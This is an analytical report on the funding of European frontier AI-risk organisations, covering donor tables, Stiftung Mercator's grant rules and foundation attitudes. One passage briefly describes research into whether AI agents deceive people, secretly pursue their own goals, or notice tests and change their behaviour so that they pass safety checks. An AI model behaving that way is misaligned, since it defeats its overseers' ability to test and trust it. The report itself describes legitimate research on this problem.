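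The nine organisations do different things. The Simon Institute in Geneva tries to reduce global catastrophic risks through cooperation among many states. Talos Network prepares people for careers in European AI policy. SaferAI, according to Manifund, researches how to assess the risks of AI systems and develops standards for managing them. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, teaches accredited courses in Paris and informs the public about AI risks, and ML4Good runs short, intensive courses in a format that CeSIA's team created. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) does research in Prague, Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank, and Future Matters in Berlin coordinates other organisations.

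| Organisation | Country | Known donors and sums | Donors' home | Traditional European foundation | Year of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA Center | Germany | GTR Foundation, €110,001–120,000; Wiesemann, €30,001–40,000; Mercator, €17,000–20,000 | Germany (Mercator possibly Swiss) | Yes | 2025 |
| Simon Institute | Switzerland | Open Philanthropy, $1,461,194; Tallinn, $907,000 | US; Estonia | None known | Tallinn 2024–26; other undated |
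| ACS | Czechia | Tallinn, $1,194,000; Moskovitz, $622,000 | Estonia; US | None known | 2024–26 |
| PauseAI Global | Netherlands | Tallinn, $1,017,000; Moskovitz, $480,000 | Estonia; US | None known | 2026 |
| ML4Good | France | Good Ventures, $954,911 | US | None known | 2025 |
| Talos Network | Germany | Open Philanthropy, $662,378; Tallinn, $123,000 | US; Estonia | None known | Tallinn 2024; other undated |
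| Future Matters | Germany | Founders Pledge, $301,600 | Not disclosed | None known | 2026 |
| SaferAI | France | Tallinn, $295,000 | Estonia | None known | 2024–25 |
| CeSIA | France | Tallinn, $193,000 | Estonia | None known | 2024 and 2026 |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | Tallinn, $70,000 | Estonia | None known | 2024 |

Tallinn supports seven of the ten organisations, with about $3.8m over three annual rounds. This excludes about $836,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists separately for some of them. About $4.2m comes from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Moskovitz's share of the 2026 round, mostly from one couple's fortune. Tallinn is Estonian, so he counts as a European donor even though an American fund recommends his grants. Americans therefore do not pay for all the frontier-risk work on the continent.

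One Estonian donor is far from a domestic funding base, because organisations can't count on getting his money every year. CeSIA received a grant in 2024, nothing in 2025 and a larger grant in 2026. SaferAI received grants in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026, while Talos and Pour Demain received them only in 2024. The Simon Institute's grant fell from $400,000 in 2025 to $143,000 in 2026, although the Fund lists another $138,000 for it separately. Some of these organisations may not have applied every year, or may have found money elsewhere. Even so, an organisation that hires researchers on permanent contracts would struggle to plan around such irregular grants.

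The table has a serious bias because a grant list shows only what one donor gave. An organisation's own accounts show what all its donors gave, but only KIRA's entry comes close to that kind of evidence. If Fondation de France had given CeSIA €30,000, the gift would not appear in Tallinn's or Good Ventures' grant lists, so "none known" is a much weaker claim than "none". Mercator's gift is known because KIRA had to report it, and fuller accounts from the other nine organisations might well reveal a few more gifts of that size. A foundation that paid most of an organisation's costs would be harder to miss, since the organisation would have strong reasons to publicise such a respectable backer.

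The choice of organisations adds to the bias. All ten are visible partly because they have a donor who publishes its grants or because they had to register as lobbyists. A research group that a Dutch family funds without publicity would not be among them. The true share of European money is probably higher than the table shows, though nobody can say by how much.

### Money that passes through other hands

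These groups often receive money through another organisation, which makes it easy to misjudge where the money comes from or where it ends up. In 2024 the Czech association Epistea received $505,000 from Tallinn on behalf of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Adding up grants by the recipient's address would credit that money to Czechia, although it was meant for work in the United States. Money for European groups also passes through American organisations. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's 2026 grants for ACS went to Epistea's American affiliate, and the first grant for the Legal Safety Lab, a Dutch organisation, went through an American legal charity. In each case the Survival and Flourishing Fund names both the project and the charity that receives the money, but many donors publish less.

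The original donor can also be hard to identify. Founders Pledge paid Future Matters, in Berlin, from a fund to which many people contribute, and it doesn't say whose money was used. Some of it could come from European company founders. Future Matters uses the grant to run standing groups across about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity. According to Founders Pledge, dozens of organisations had each tracked the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model separately, which led to duplicated work and contradictory public statements. Future Matters took over two of the groups from organisations that could not keep them going. The grant pays for coordination, which few donors find exciting, and is larger than the total KIRA received in gifts in 2025.

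Talos Network passes on its donors' support by placing people at other organisations. It puts the cost of a six-month placement at €20,000 and lists the Simon Institute, SaferAI, Pour Demain and the Berlin think tank interface among the hosts. It also places people at more conventional institutions, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and the OECD's AI policy observatory. A host benefits from Talos's donors, who include Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but might never list them among its own.

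Talos has appealed for €200,000 to broaden its donor base. It says institutional constraints prevent its existing funders from paying for placements in government and some other organisations. Talos doesn't specify the constraints, but a ministry might hesitate to take on staff whose salaries come from a foreign technology fortune, and a donor might have legal reasons of its own. A new European donor would let Talos fund placements that it couldn't fund with more money from its current backers. The sum is modest and would cover ten placements, while Mercator's gift to KIRA would have paid for nearly one.

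### Small teams and a failed fortune

Several of these organisations have operated with very little money. When Manifund described SaferAI's plans, the executive director, Siméon Campos, drew no salary and lived on other grants. With another $300,000, SaferAI would have paid him a salary, hired machine-learning researchers to work on risk models and bought more of its part-time senior advisers' time. Its leaders thought they could use more than €2m. That figure may be too high, since organisations tend to be optimistic about how much they could spend well, but an unpaid director is a fairly clear sign that the organisation is short of money.

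After launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, CeSIA sought money for diplomacy to turn the signatures into binding agreements during 2026. Its proposal on the funding platform Manifund, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, set a minimum of $150,000 and a goal of $400,000. With 30 days left before the deadline of 3 January 2026, donors there had pledged nothing. Lack of interest is not the only possible explanation. On an earlier CeSIA appeal, a would-be donor complained on Manifund that a high minimum, a short deadline and low visibility had made it impossible to contribute. Large donors also tend to arrange grants privately. Still, with Nobel laureates among the campaign's supporters, CeSIA might have hoped for some early pledges from European donors.

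The Simon Institute has had the opposite problem, a generous donor that collapsed. By June 2022 it had received about $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to an EA Forum entry on the institute. These were its two largest known backers before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, a foreign fortune that turned out to be worthless, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended Tallinn's grants. Traditional foundations give less and move more slowly, but they rarely go bankrupt. The institute survived, and Open Philanthropy later gave it nearly $1.5m over two years.

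American donors don't treat the continent as their first priority either. In June 2025, Good Ventures awarded $25.6m to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in London, which was 27 times what it granted to ML4Good that month. The gap may reflect BlueDot's much larger scale rather than prejudice against continental groups, but the American money reaching the continent is still small by its donors' standards.

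### Tübingen and Stuttgart

German universities and research institutes follow a similar pattern. Maksym Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a centre for basic AI research, in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment. He studies the risks from autonomous AI agents and how to test frontier models rigorously enough for the public to know what they can do. Coefficient Giving awarded $1m for this research, according to the institute's announcement, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*.

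The institute itself exists largely thanks to the Hector Foundation, a German private foundation that the SAP co-founder Hans-Werner Hector set up with his wife. The foundation's money gave a safety group a place to grow, and an American donor paid for the group's expansion. A founder's money buys things that a project grant usually doesn't, including a building, an administration and posts that last for years. It also allowed the institute to hire a good safety researcher when it found one. To that extent, German philanthropy already supports frontier-risk work in Tübingen, but a search for grants with "AI safety" in the title would miss it.

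The Hector Foundation backed excellent AI research in general and the institute's scientists decided what to study, so it doesn't follow that the foundation chose this subject. There is also no sign that the foundation refused to pay for safety. Andriushchenko may never have asked, since Coefficient Giving was already looking for work like his. The case mainly shows that a foundation can end up supporting frontier-risk research without forming a view on catastrophic risk, if it gives researchers enough freedom.

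Two American funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, support the AI safety research of Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group at the University of Stuttgart. He is investigating whether AI agents deceive people or secretly pursue goals of their own, and whether advanced models notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that did so could pass a safety test and still behave dangerously afterwards. The university's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) names the funders but does not give the amounts.

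Hagendorff and Andriushchenko are serious academics at respected German institutions, so a foundation could have supported this field without funding an unfamiliar campaign group. Mercator's grant to Bonn and Cambridge was larger than the one in Tübingen, but it paid for research on ethics. Two laboratories are too few to establish a pattern, and both researchers presumably applied where money for their topic was easiest to find. But that is part of the explanation, because a German scientist who wants to study deceptive AI knows which American organisations to approach and has no equally obvious funder at home.

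### How interface changes the answer

The Berlin think tank interface, formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, has traditional foundations among its funders, unlike the ten organisations. It works on cybersecurity, surveillance, online platforms, microchips and AI, and it wrote the brief on AI Gigafactories with Bertelsmann Stiftung. Open Philanthropy gave it €390,528 (about $444,000 at the time) for reports on where AI experts move and how the global microchip supply chain works. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, although preventing catastrophe is not interface's main aim.

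The reasoning is presumably that developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, so a government that understands the supply chain knows better who can build such models and where it could intervene. Information on where experts move helps in the same way. But a government could use the same reports to compete for factories and talent, or to avoid shortages.

Six German foundations supported interface in 2024 with a combined €560,000, according to interface's *Financial Transparency*. Mercator gave €305,000, Robert Bosch Stiftung gave €100,000, and the DATEV, Carl Zeiss and Evonik foundations and the German Foundation for Peace Research gave the rest. American donors gave more, with about €1.31m coming from the Hewlett Foundation and its partners, Luminate, Coefficient Giving and the Open Society Foundations. These proportions are approximate, because the listed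 foundation grants add up to almost €2m, while interface reports only €1.35m in foundation income for the year. Some grants may cover more than one year.

Coefficient Giving and Mercator both supported interface's chips programme and its data science unit, although Mercator had no programme on AI risk. A frontier-risk organisation that proposed work on chips or the AI Act to Mercator might therefore not need to persuade Mercator's trustees that AI could kill millions of people. It could offer work that is useful whether or not they believe this, as interface does.

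How much traditional foundations pay for frontier-risk work depends heavily on whether interface is counted. A strict definition covers only groups whose main stated aim is to reduce the gravest risks from AI, which excludes interface. It arguably also excludes KIRA, which describes its subject as the social effects of advanced AI, including the opportunities. If both are excluded, the known contribution of traditional foundations is zero. Including only KIRA, whose lobbying is mostly about frontier models, raises it to between €17,000 and €20,000 in 2025.

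A broad definition would count any organisation whose work could help governments manage frontier AI, including the whole €560,000 for interface. It would also include the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels and Norway's Langsikt, a centre for long-term policy. CFG's *Our funding* says the organisation began with money from two philanthropic foundations, and Tallinn gave Langsikt $199,000 in 2024. This definition is too broad, because much of interface's budget pays for work on surveillance or online platforms. If only the money that interface assigns specifically to AI governance counts, its figure falls to €32,000, all from the Carl Zeiss foundation. Mercator's €305,000 can't be split by topic because it is a single sum covering chips, data science and platform regulation.

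The strict reading fits the definition of frontier-risk work better and is the fairer test of whether a foundation has accepted the case for that work. The broad reading is more useful to a fundraiser because it shows which foundations already employ people who would understand a proposal.

Tallinn, the best-known European donor to frontier-risk work, has also funded neighbouring subjects. In 2026 he gave $142,000 to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends the freedoms of civil society, and $170,000 to the Civic Machines Lab at the Technical University of Munich. In an earlier round he gave $178,000 to AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of online platforms. Foxglove, a grantee of the European AI & Society Fund, received $5,000 from him in 2024. Each of the three larger grants is several times Mercator's gift to KIRA. On this thin record, he has been more willing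 to fund neighbouring subjects than the traditional foundations have been to fund frontier-risk work.

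## How do foundations take up a new field, and what slows them?

Tallinn can back an unfamiliar group once his evaluators recommend it. At a large foundation, the work has to fit the purposes in the statutes, a multi-year strategy and one of the programmes, and then a programme manager and a board have to want it. A frontier-risk proposal could fail at any of these points. At Stiftung Mercator, the written rules are a smaller obstacle than they look, and more seems to depend on whether someone inside the foundation takes up the subject.

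### A proposal at Stiftung Mercator

Suppose a small French organisation asks Mercator for €300,000 over three years to check whether the makers of frontier models meet their duties under the AI Act. The work must first fit Mercator's broad charitable purposes, which include science and research, education, international understanding and public health, according to *Funding Organization*, an entry in the University of Bayreuth's research database. Research on AI risk fits easily. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2023) also states in its statutes that it should develop solutions to problems in many areas of society, though this helps outside groups little because it mostly runs its own projects. Charitable purposes probably don't keep frontier-risk work out of either foundation.

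An applicant's legal status can be a hurdle. Stiftung Mercator's *FAQ for Applicants* restricts grants to non-profit and public bodies in Germany and to foreign organisations that meet all the requirements of German non-profit law. Mercator has to prove to the German tax authorities that a foreign recipient qualifies, and its *Auslandsprüfvermerk (Verification of foreign organisations)* (2024) explains the check. The recipient's statutes must forbid it to pay profits to its members and require it to give any remaining assets to a similar non-profit if it closes. Its administrative costs must stay within a range that the courts and tax authorities accept. It also has to supply a certified translation of its statutes, an activity report, certified audited accounts and a statement that it has no taxable business income in Germany.

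Seven of the ten frontier-risk organisations with known donors are outside Germany and would face this check. An established institute could treat it as routine paperwork, but audits and certified translations would be a real expense for SaferAI, whose director once worked there without a salary. Groups elsewhere in the EU or the European Economic Area can ask Germany's Federal Central Tax Office to assess their non-profit status and enter them in its charity register, which might make German donors' checks easier. Swiss groups such as the Simon Institute can't do this, because Switzerland belongs to neither.

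Applicants can work around the rule on foreign recipients. A German organisation can apply for a project abroad, and a foreign one can find a German partner, as Cambridge did when it shared Mercator's grant for ethical AI with the University of Bonn. The rule also doesn't explain why so few groups inside Germany have money from Mercator. Of KIRA, Talos Network and Future Matters, which are all based in Germany, only KIRA has a known grant from Mercator.

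Stiftung Mercator also won't fund international work with no discernible relevance to Germany. The French group would meet this condition because the AI Act applies in Germany, but a Prague laboratory doing basic research on alignment would have to explain the connection. Mercator doesn't pay to develop technical products outside its own projects, which might rule out a grant to build a tool for testing models. It also doesn't make funding commitments without an end date.

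A foundation's strategy cycle can also delay its entry into a new field. Stiftung Mercator's *Start of the new five year strategy period* announced the current strategy at the beginning of 2026, so the next full revision is probably due around the end of 2030. That is a long wait for anyone who finds the "Europe 2031" scenario plausible. Lars Grotewold, who became the foundation's chairman in January 2026, promises to adapt its work during the five years and speaks of a willingness to take "informed risks". But Mercator added its last new subject, digital society, as one of four main themes in a new strategy in 2021. It had begun to look at the subject before the pandemic, which suggests a year or more between first interest and a programme.

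The French group would apply to Stiftung Mercator's digital programme, which aims to make digital technologies in Germany and Europe follow democratic rights and values and calls for ambitious enforcement of the EU's new AI law. The group could therefore describe its project as enforcement and leave human extinction out of the proposal. A scientist who studies whether models deceive their testers would find it harder to fit the programme, because its stated aims concern the state, markets and public debate.

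According to Stiftung Mercator's *Information for applicants*, applicants first send a description of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, a page at most. Staff take up to six weeks to assess it and accept no enquiries in the meantime. If they like the idea, they invite a full proposal with measurable objectives, milestones, a budget and an evaluation plan, and they often ask an independent expert to review it. A successful application takes several months.

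Measurable objectives are particularly hard to set for frontier-risk work, because when no catastrophe happens, a donor can't tell whether a grant helped to prevent one. Siméon Campos, who also knows the applicant's side as director of SaferAI, makes this point with Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Donors have to rely on indirect signs of success, and people in the field disagree about which signs are good.

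Critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI still disagree about whether it did good or harm, even though OpenAI has clearly succeeded since. Critics think the grant helped the company speed up AI development and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. A Mercator programme manager who asked for proof of impact would face the same problem. The French group could promise something measurable, such as examining ten companies and publishing its findings, but nobody could calculate how much this had reduced the risk.

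Expert review may also count against some applicants. According to Campos and Schiff, the early donors funded people without the usual credentials because the subject had no degree courses or established careers. Researchers published much of their work on internet forums, without formal peer review. A reviewer who looked for journal articles and university posts might well mark such applicants down. This is less of a problem for scientists like those in Tübingen and Stuttgart, who have conventional academic positions.

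At Mercator, an advisory board committee makes the final decision on grants of €100,000 or more, while the executive board and the committee's chairperson decide jointly on smaller ones. The French group's €300,000 would go to the full committee, but a €90,000 pilot project would not. If the gift to KIRA came from the foundation in Essen, it was far below this limit. Sympathetic staff can therefore use a small grant to try out a new subject without going to the full committee. Mercator's grant list covers only approved projects, so it doesn't show whether the committee has ever turned down a frontier-risk proposal.

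### What foundation staff told the European AI & Society Fund

The best evidence on what happens inside foundations comes from two studies by the European AI & Society Fund. Julia Reinhardt interviewed foundations for both. The first, *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021), came out when the Fund was called the European AI Fund. For the second, *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), she spoke to 11 foundations that had not joined the Fund. The Fund's staff also looked up public information on 32 others, although their list has only 30 names.

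| | 2021 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| European interviewees | Ten, three of which mainly receive grants | Eleven foundations |
| AI in programme names | None | Few |
| Main reservations | Compromises involved in joining a pooled fund | Lack of expertise; fear of diluting existing work |
| Outside events | New EU laws on AI and platforms | ChatGPT; war in Ukraine, climate change and inflation |
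| American funding against AI bias | Likely to grow | Already receding |

In 2021 the European foundations paid for their AI work under headings such as "Human Rights" or "Public Interest". Typical budgets were €1m to €3m a year, often divided among many recipients, while the American programmes in the study had $3m to $14m. Two years later most interviewees said their main concern was democracy, a cause that many European foundations adopted because of Nazism and the Second World War. They accepted that supporting democracy now included work on technology, but they were slow to change their grants. Reinhardt attributed this to legal and institutional constraints, caution about risk, and a belief among staff or trustees that they didn't know enough.

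She found that a foundation usually needed a champion to make its first move into the subject. In one case, a trustee who had become interested in AI directed some money to two conferences. Nobody on the staff had the knowledge to build on this, and they saw the field as "too complicated" and "too technical", so further grants were unlikely. A trustee can evidently get a subject funded once, but further funding requires someone who can find and assess new projects.

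Another foundation works with young people from immigrant families. A programme manager there worried that AI was exposing them to disinformation and extremism, and asked the leadership to extend the foundation's work to cover this. The leaders were afraid of "diluting" their existing work, and the manager didn't expect to persuade them. The manager knew the subject and could show a clear link to the people the foundation serves, but had no power over its strategy. Persuading the same foundation to fund research on loss of human control would be even harder, because the link to these young people is much weaker.

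Foundations lack expertise partly by choice. One programme manager who knew little about AI was confident that outside contractors could fill the gap. When Mercator set up its digital programme, it found a director, Hustedt, who had already run Bertelsmann's work on algorithms.

Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations, took a top-down approach to digital transformation. It made the subject one of three main challenges in its five-year strategy and identified about 23 members that already worked on it or could do so. It then had trouble finding qualified staff. Reinhardt thought the top-down approach might achieve more in less time than the gradual change she saw elsewhere.

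Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of change, because only four European foundations took part in both: Stiftung Mercator Switzerland, the Schöpflin Foundation, the Sigrid Rausing Trust and the Zeit-Stiftung. Awareness of AI had clearly grown by 2023, and ChatGPT made it easier for staff to argue for the subject, but funding grew more slowly. Greater interest may not bring many new donors, as in the United States, where few appeared after interest rose sharply in 2017 and 2020.

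Adessium and Compagnia di San Paolo, which Reinhardt interviewed in 2021, eventually gave to the European AI & Society Fund's latest campaign, as did Fondation de France from the 2023 group. Compagnia di San Paolo had shown no explicit interest in joining when she spoke to it. The Fund had 14 partners in mid-2023, and 18 partners contributed to the campaign. By its own account, the Fund has increased its annual income from €1.5m to €5.5m since 2020. A frontier-risk fundraiser should probably expect to spend several years building a relationship with a foundation before it gives anything.

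### Why the interviews explain only part of the pattern

Both studies were about work on AI and society. The European AI Fund published its interview questions, which cover when and why a foundation took up AI, whom it supports, what it hopes to achieve and whether it might join the Fund. None mentions catastrophic risk. But Reinhardt also interviewed Open Philanthropy for the same study and described its programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, so she knew such funding existed.

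The interviews help explain why foundations are slow to take up AI at all, but not why a foundation that already funds AI work chooses a watchdog over a frontier-risk group. Mercator and Bertelsmann already had specialist staff, so "too technical" is a poor explanation for what those two support.

The Fund also has an interest in the answer, because it raises money for AI-and-society groups. About a year after the second study, the European AI & Society Fund's *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge* announced a drive for €10m, with more than €4m already pledged. The Fund offers expertise and contacts to hesitant foundations, so it will naturally notice when they lack them. The studies are still fairly candid, reporting that some foundations reject pooled funds on principle and that giving to the field might stop growing.

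The Fund isn't neutral about frontier-risk donors either. In its 2023 study, it complained that Silicon Valley money had helped make existential risk prominent in the debate. Catherine Miller (2025), who was the Fund's director, urged caution in *Turning the tide on AI* about OpenAI's claim to know how to build AI with general human abilities. A foundation officer privately worried about such systems may not have raised the subject with the Fund's interviewers.

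The European AI & Society Fund found little contact between the new foundations built on technology fortunes and Europe's older ones, with a few exceptions such as Luminate. The new foundations tend to be directed more by their founders and to have fewer formal checks. If programme managers pick up subjects from colleagues at other foundations, this lack of contact would slow the spread of interest in frontier risk. Digital-rights donors have had more help making contact. The Fund runs informal lunches for foundations, and its *It's About People* describes an Amsterdam summit on AI and philanthropy that drew more than 50 funders.

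### Invitations, project grants and other crises

Some foundations accept applications only from groups they have invited. Many of the Fund's grantees named this as a barrier in 2023 because they first had to find someone to introduce them. The Fund can introduce its own grantees. A frontier-risk group whose contacts are mostly American donors might not know anyone at a family foundation in Hamburg or Milan. Mercator, by contrast, lets anyone send a draft at any time.

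Grant terms also matter. The grantees most wanted core funding for several years, and some reported that without it they had to offer staff short, insecure contracts. Stiftung Mercator's projects normally have fixed start and end dates. The foundation can extend a project that runs late, but it adds no money for the extra time, and recipients have to return whatever they don't spend. These terms suit a university study with a clear end better than a small think tank that has to pay rent and keep its researchers.

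Some European foundations do give core funding, however. In 2021 the Schöpflin Foundation gave it for three to ten years, typically at €50,000 to €200,000 a year, and the Sigrid Rausing Trust usually supported all of a grantee's work. Mercator's four-year grant to AlgorithmWatch is also core funding. AlgorithmWatch's *From evidence to impact* describes another, probably earlier, Mercator grant for three years of work to influence digital policy. A frontier-risk group might likewise have to complete a project or two before Mercator would pay its general costs.

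Competition from other emergencies also slows foundations down. In 2023 the Fund complained that the war in Ukraine, climate change and inflation left little room for a new subject. Philea, an association of European foundations, reports in *Philanthropy, people, planet, pressure… and progress?* (2026) that its members have put climate, equality and democracy, but not AI, at the top of their agenda since 2022. Philea's own group on data science and AI spent part of 2025 working out its position on these subjects, according to Philea's *Empowering the Community*.

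Stiftung Mercator responded to the pressure on democracy with new projects. *Committed to a resilient democracy and society* (2025) gives the example of a non-partisan initiative to reform the German state, which the foundation has supported since late 2024. Money spent on such crises isn't available for any work on AI, including AlgorithmWatch's. This may explain why foundations' digital budgets are small, but not how foundations divide those budgets.

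### Do frontier-risk groups apply?

It is unclear how many frontier-risk organisations ask traditional foundations for money. The lack of grants would be strong evidence of what trustees think of the subject if dozens had applied and failed, but weak evidence if hardly any had applied.

Groups working on AI risk have good reasons not to approach European funders. Stiftung Mercator says that applications far exceed the money it has. The European AI & Society Fund received a record 325 proposals in 2025 and awarded €2.4m that year, or about €7,400 per proposal received, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). A small team with no fundraiser might sensibly write to Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund instead, where the staff or evaluators already know the subject and why it matters.

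However, KIRA did get money from a Mercator foundation, so at least one group has had some contact. Talos Network has publicly appealed for new kinds of donor, so it would have reason to try the large German foundations. Neither example shows how many groups approach foundations. Mercator's staff assess every draft, so they could largely settle the question for Mercator by counting the drafts that concern frontier risk.

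Applicants are unlikely to volunteer the information. The Fund's grantees described their finances only in confidence, because they feared that speaking openly would hurt their chances of getting grants. A frontier-risk group that Mercator had turned down would have the same reason to keep quiet, especially if it hoped to apply again. Foundation staff seem just as reluctant to talk. The anonymous accounts in the 2023 study are the closest thing to direct testimony, but they are about a different kind of AI work.

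### The climate comparison

European foundations can learn a technical subject when they want to. Climate policy involves electricity grids, carbon markets and models of the atmosphere, and few trustees are experts in any of these. Even so, Philea (2026) counted 9,488 environmental grants, worth €2.2bn, by 169 large European foundations in 2024. Climate policy accounts for only part of that total.

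A foundation can acquire the expertise, as Mercator did on climate. Its new chairman, Grotewold, trained as a molecular biologist and worked for the body that advises the German government on science. From 2009 he built up the foundation's climate division. He also co-founded several organisations that could supply the knowledge Mercator lacked, including the think tank Agora Energiewende, a climate research institute and an energy news service. A sister organisation, Agora Verkehrswende, works on transport. Its *Satzung der Agora Transport Transformation gGmbH, Essen* (2020) includes science and research among its charitable purposes and allows it to commission studies of the consequences of new technology. A foundation could set up an institute on frontier AI in much the same way.

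Climate work had advantages that frontier-risk work lacks. Environmental protection is one of Mercator's stated charitable purposes. Donors can also track carbon emissions, water quality or the number of species in a forest, as Campos and Schiff point out, but frontier-risk donors have no such measures. Campos and Schiff add that climate campaigners presented their cause early on as a social problem and won a mass following, while people worried about extreme AI risk treated it mainly as a technical problem. Even digital-rights groups are far behind the environmental movement. AlgorithmWatch cites WWF and Greenpeace as examples of what civil society can achieve, and mentions how much money they have.

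Climate also had a persistent advocate inside Mercator in Grotewold, who led the division for about 17 years and now runs the foundation. He may be more open than most chairmen to an unfamiliar technical field, though he has given no sign of wanting to take up work on frontier risk. Hustedt's programme is the obvious place for that work to start, and a grant of less than €100,000 wouldn't need the full committee's approval.

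## Do foundations disagree with the case for frontier-risk work?

A foundation with no frontier-risk grants may think that people exaggerate the danger, may take it seriously but care more about something else, or may never have discussed it. Its list of grants looks the same in each case, so only its own statements can show which position it holds. In its statements, one large continental foundation has come close to rejecting the case for frontier-risk work. None is on record as accepting the case while ranking other work higher, and most have said nothing clear.

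### What foundations have said

Bertelsmann Stiftung came closest to rejecting the case for frontier-risk work when it complained, in about 2024, that "dystopian horror scenarios" distracted people from measurable harms. The foundation was objecting to the emphasis on such scenarios more than denying that a catastrophe was possible. The statement is also old by AI standards.

The European AI & Society Fund, to which several of these foundations contribute, has been more outspoken. In June 2023 it wrote that "a flood of Silicon Valley money" had gone into effective altruism and the associated longtermism, which gives great weight to how today's decisions affect the far future. The Fund thought this money had helped push existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, into the AI debate. It criticised the Silicon Valley donors and their influence but gave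 no view on whether the danger was real. The Fund's own donors do not necessarily agree with everything its staff write.

Robert Bosch Stiftung wrote in 2026 that the technology industry's warnings of upheaval deserved attention "not out of alarmism" but because technological change always affects people, institutions and social cohesion. This was probably not a dismissal of people who predict disaster, because the foundation was describing its own motives and the warnings it mentioned were about society and work. It also asked what it would be willing to lose in order to gain something new, which suggests that it takes the prospect of upheaval seriously. But it took no position on mass death or loss of human control, so it belongs with the foundations that have said nothing about those risks. On present evidence, so do the Volkswagen Foundation, Fondation de France and Compagnia di San Paolo.

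The apparent absence of a middle position is the least believable part of this picture. Plenty of trustees probably think that the danger is real but that schools, refugees or the climate come first. Foundations announce what they fund, but they rarely explain which other causes they considered.

### Mercator's debate on Europe 2031

Stiftung Mercator has said little about catastrophic risk, but it has engaged with people who worry about it. Its August 2026 debate was about the "Europe 2031" scenario, which follows two friends, a young European Commission official and an entrepreneur who has moved to Silicon Valley. The story starts in January 2025 and sticks to real events until mid-2026. Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing power and America has 80%, according to the scenario's website summary, so Europe has little leverage when Washington decides which partners get new frontier models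 first. By 2031, American and Chinese buyers are making offers for European industry, and the official ends up emigrating to the United States.

The authors' main remedy is to build far more computing power in Europe. One of them, Maximilian Negele, discussed it on the podcast *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) with Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Kaltheuner said the authors wanted about 15% of the world's AI computing power on European soil by 2031, which she calculated would add as much electricity demand as the whole of Germany had in 2024. Negele would let American companies build the data centres if European ones won't, because being able to physically shut the centres down would give a government bargaining power.

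All this is about sovereignty, and the link to frontier risk is easy to miss. The notes to Europe 2031 (2026) describe a "serious chance" that advanced AI goes badly wrong, in the worst cases through human extinction, and give reducing this danger as one reason for wanting a strong Europe. Philip Fox, the co-author whom Mercator invited to talk about sovereignty, also works on frontier risk. He leads work on European AI policy at the KIRA Center and co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*.

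Fox's opponent, Max von Thun, thinks the scenario is much too pessimistic about European governments. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, he points out that the story treats the Digital Services Act as unimportant. In the story, divided member states also never use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU respond to foreign threats by limiting access to its market. He also thinks competition law and the Digital Markets Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. The two men seem to agree on much of the problem and disagree mainly about the solution.

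Stiftung Mercator announced the event as a search for common ground, with its digital director, Carla Hustedt, as moderator. The foundation asked what a European AI strategy would look like if competitiveness, democratic resilience and public value supported one another. It wrote that critics have "pointed out false premises" in the scenario. The verb "pointed out" leans slightly towards von Thun's side, but one verb in an event notice is weak evidence of the foundation's view. Inviting both sides to debate does not amount to endorsing or funding either.

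We would learn more from a grant for the follow-up. The authors did most of the work in their free time, and the Arq Foundation, where two of them work, paid for costs such as the website and translation. They have asked philanthropic funders to get in touch and say they are already talking to several, whom they don't name. In September 2026 Fox and others published a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe", which AIDAQ describes as a detailed action plan for the EU and its member states. Mercator could fund part of that work without accepting everything in the scenario.

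### Does worry about catastrophe take money from present harms?

Bertelsmann's complaint about attention is common. *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes it more sharply, accusing wealthy parties in the global North of trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring existing suffering. The paper still argues that policymakers shouldn't dismiss existential risk entirely.

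Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how much these would matter.

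The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, those who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. That figure and its p-value imply a plausible range from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

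The experiments are decent evidence about newspaper readers but much weaker evidence about foundations. Participants read a few headlines once, none were in continental Europe, and none had a budget to divide. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false, but the experiments can't support such a broad rule.

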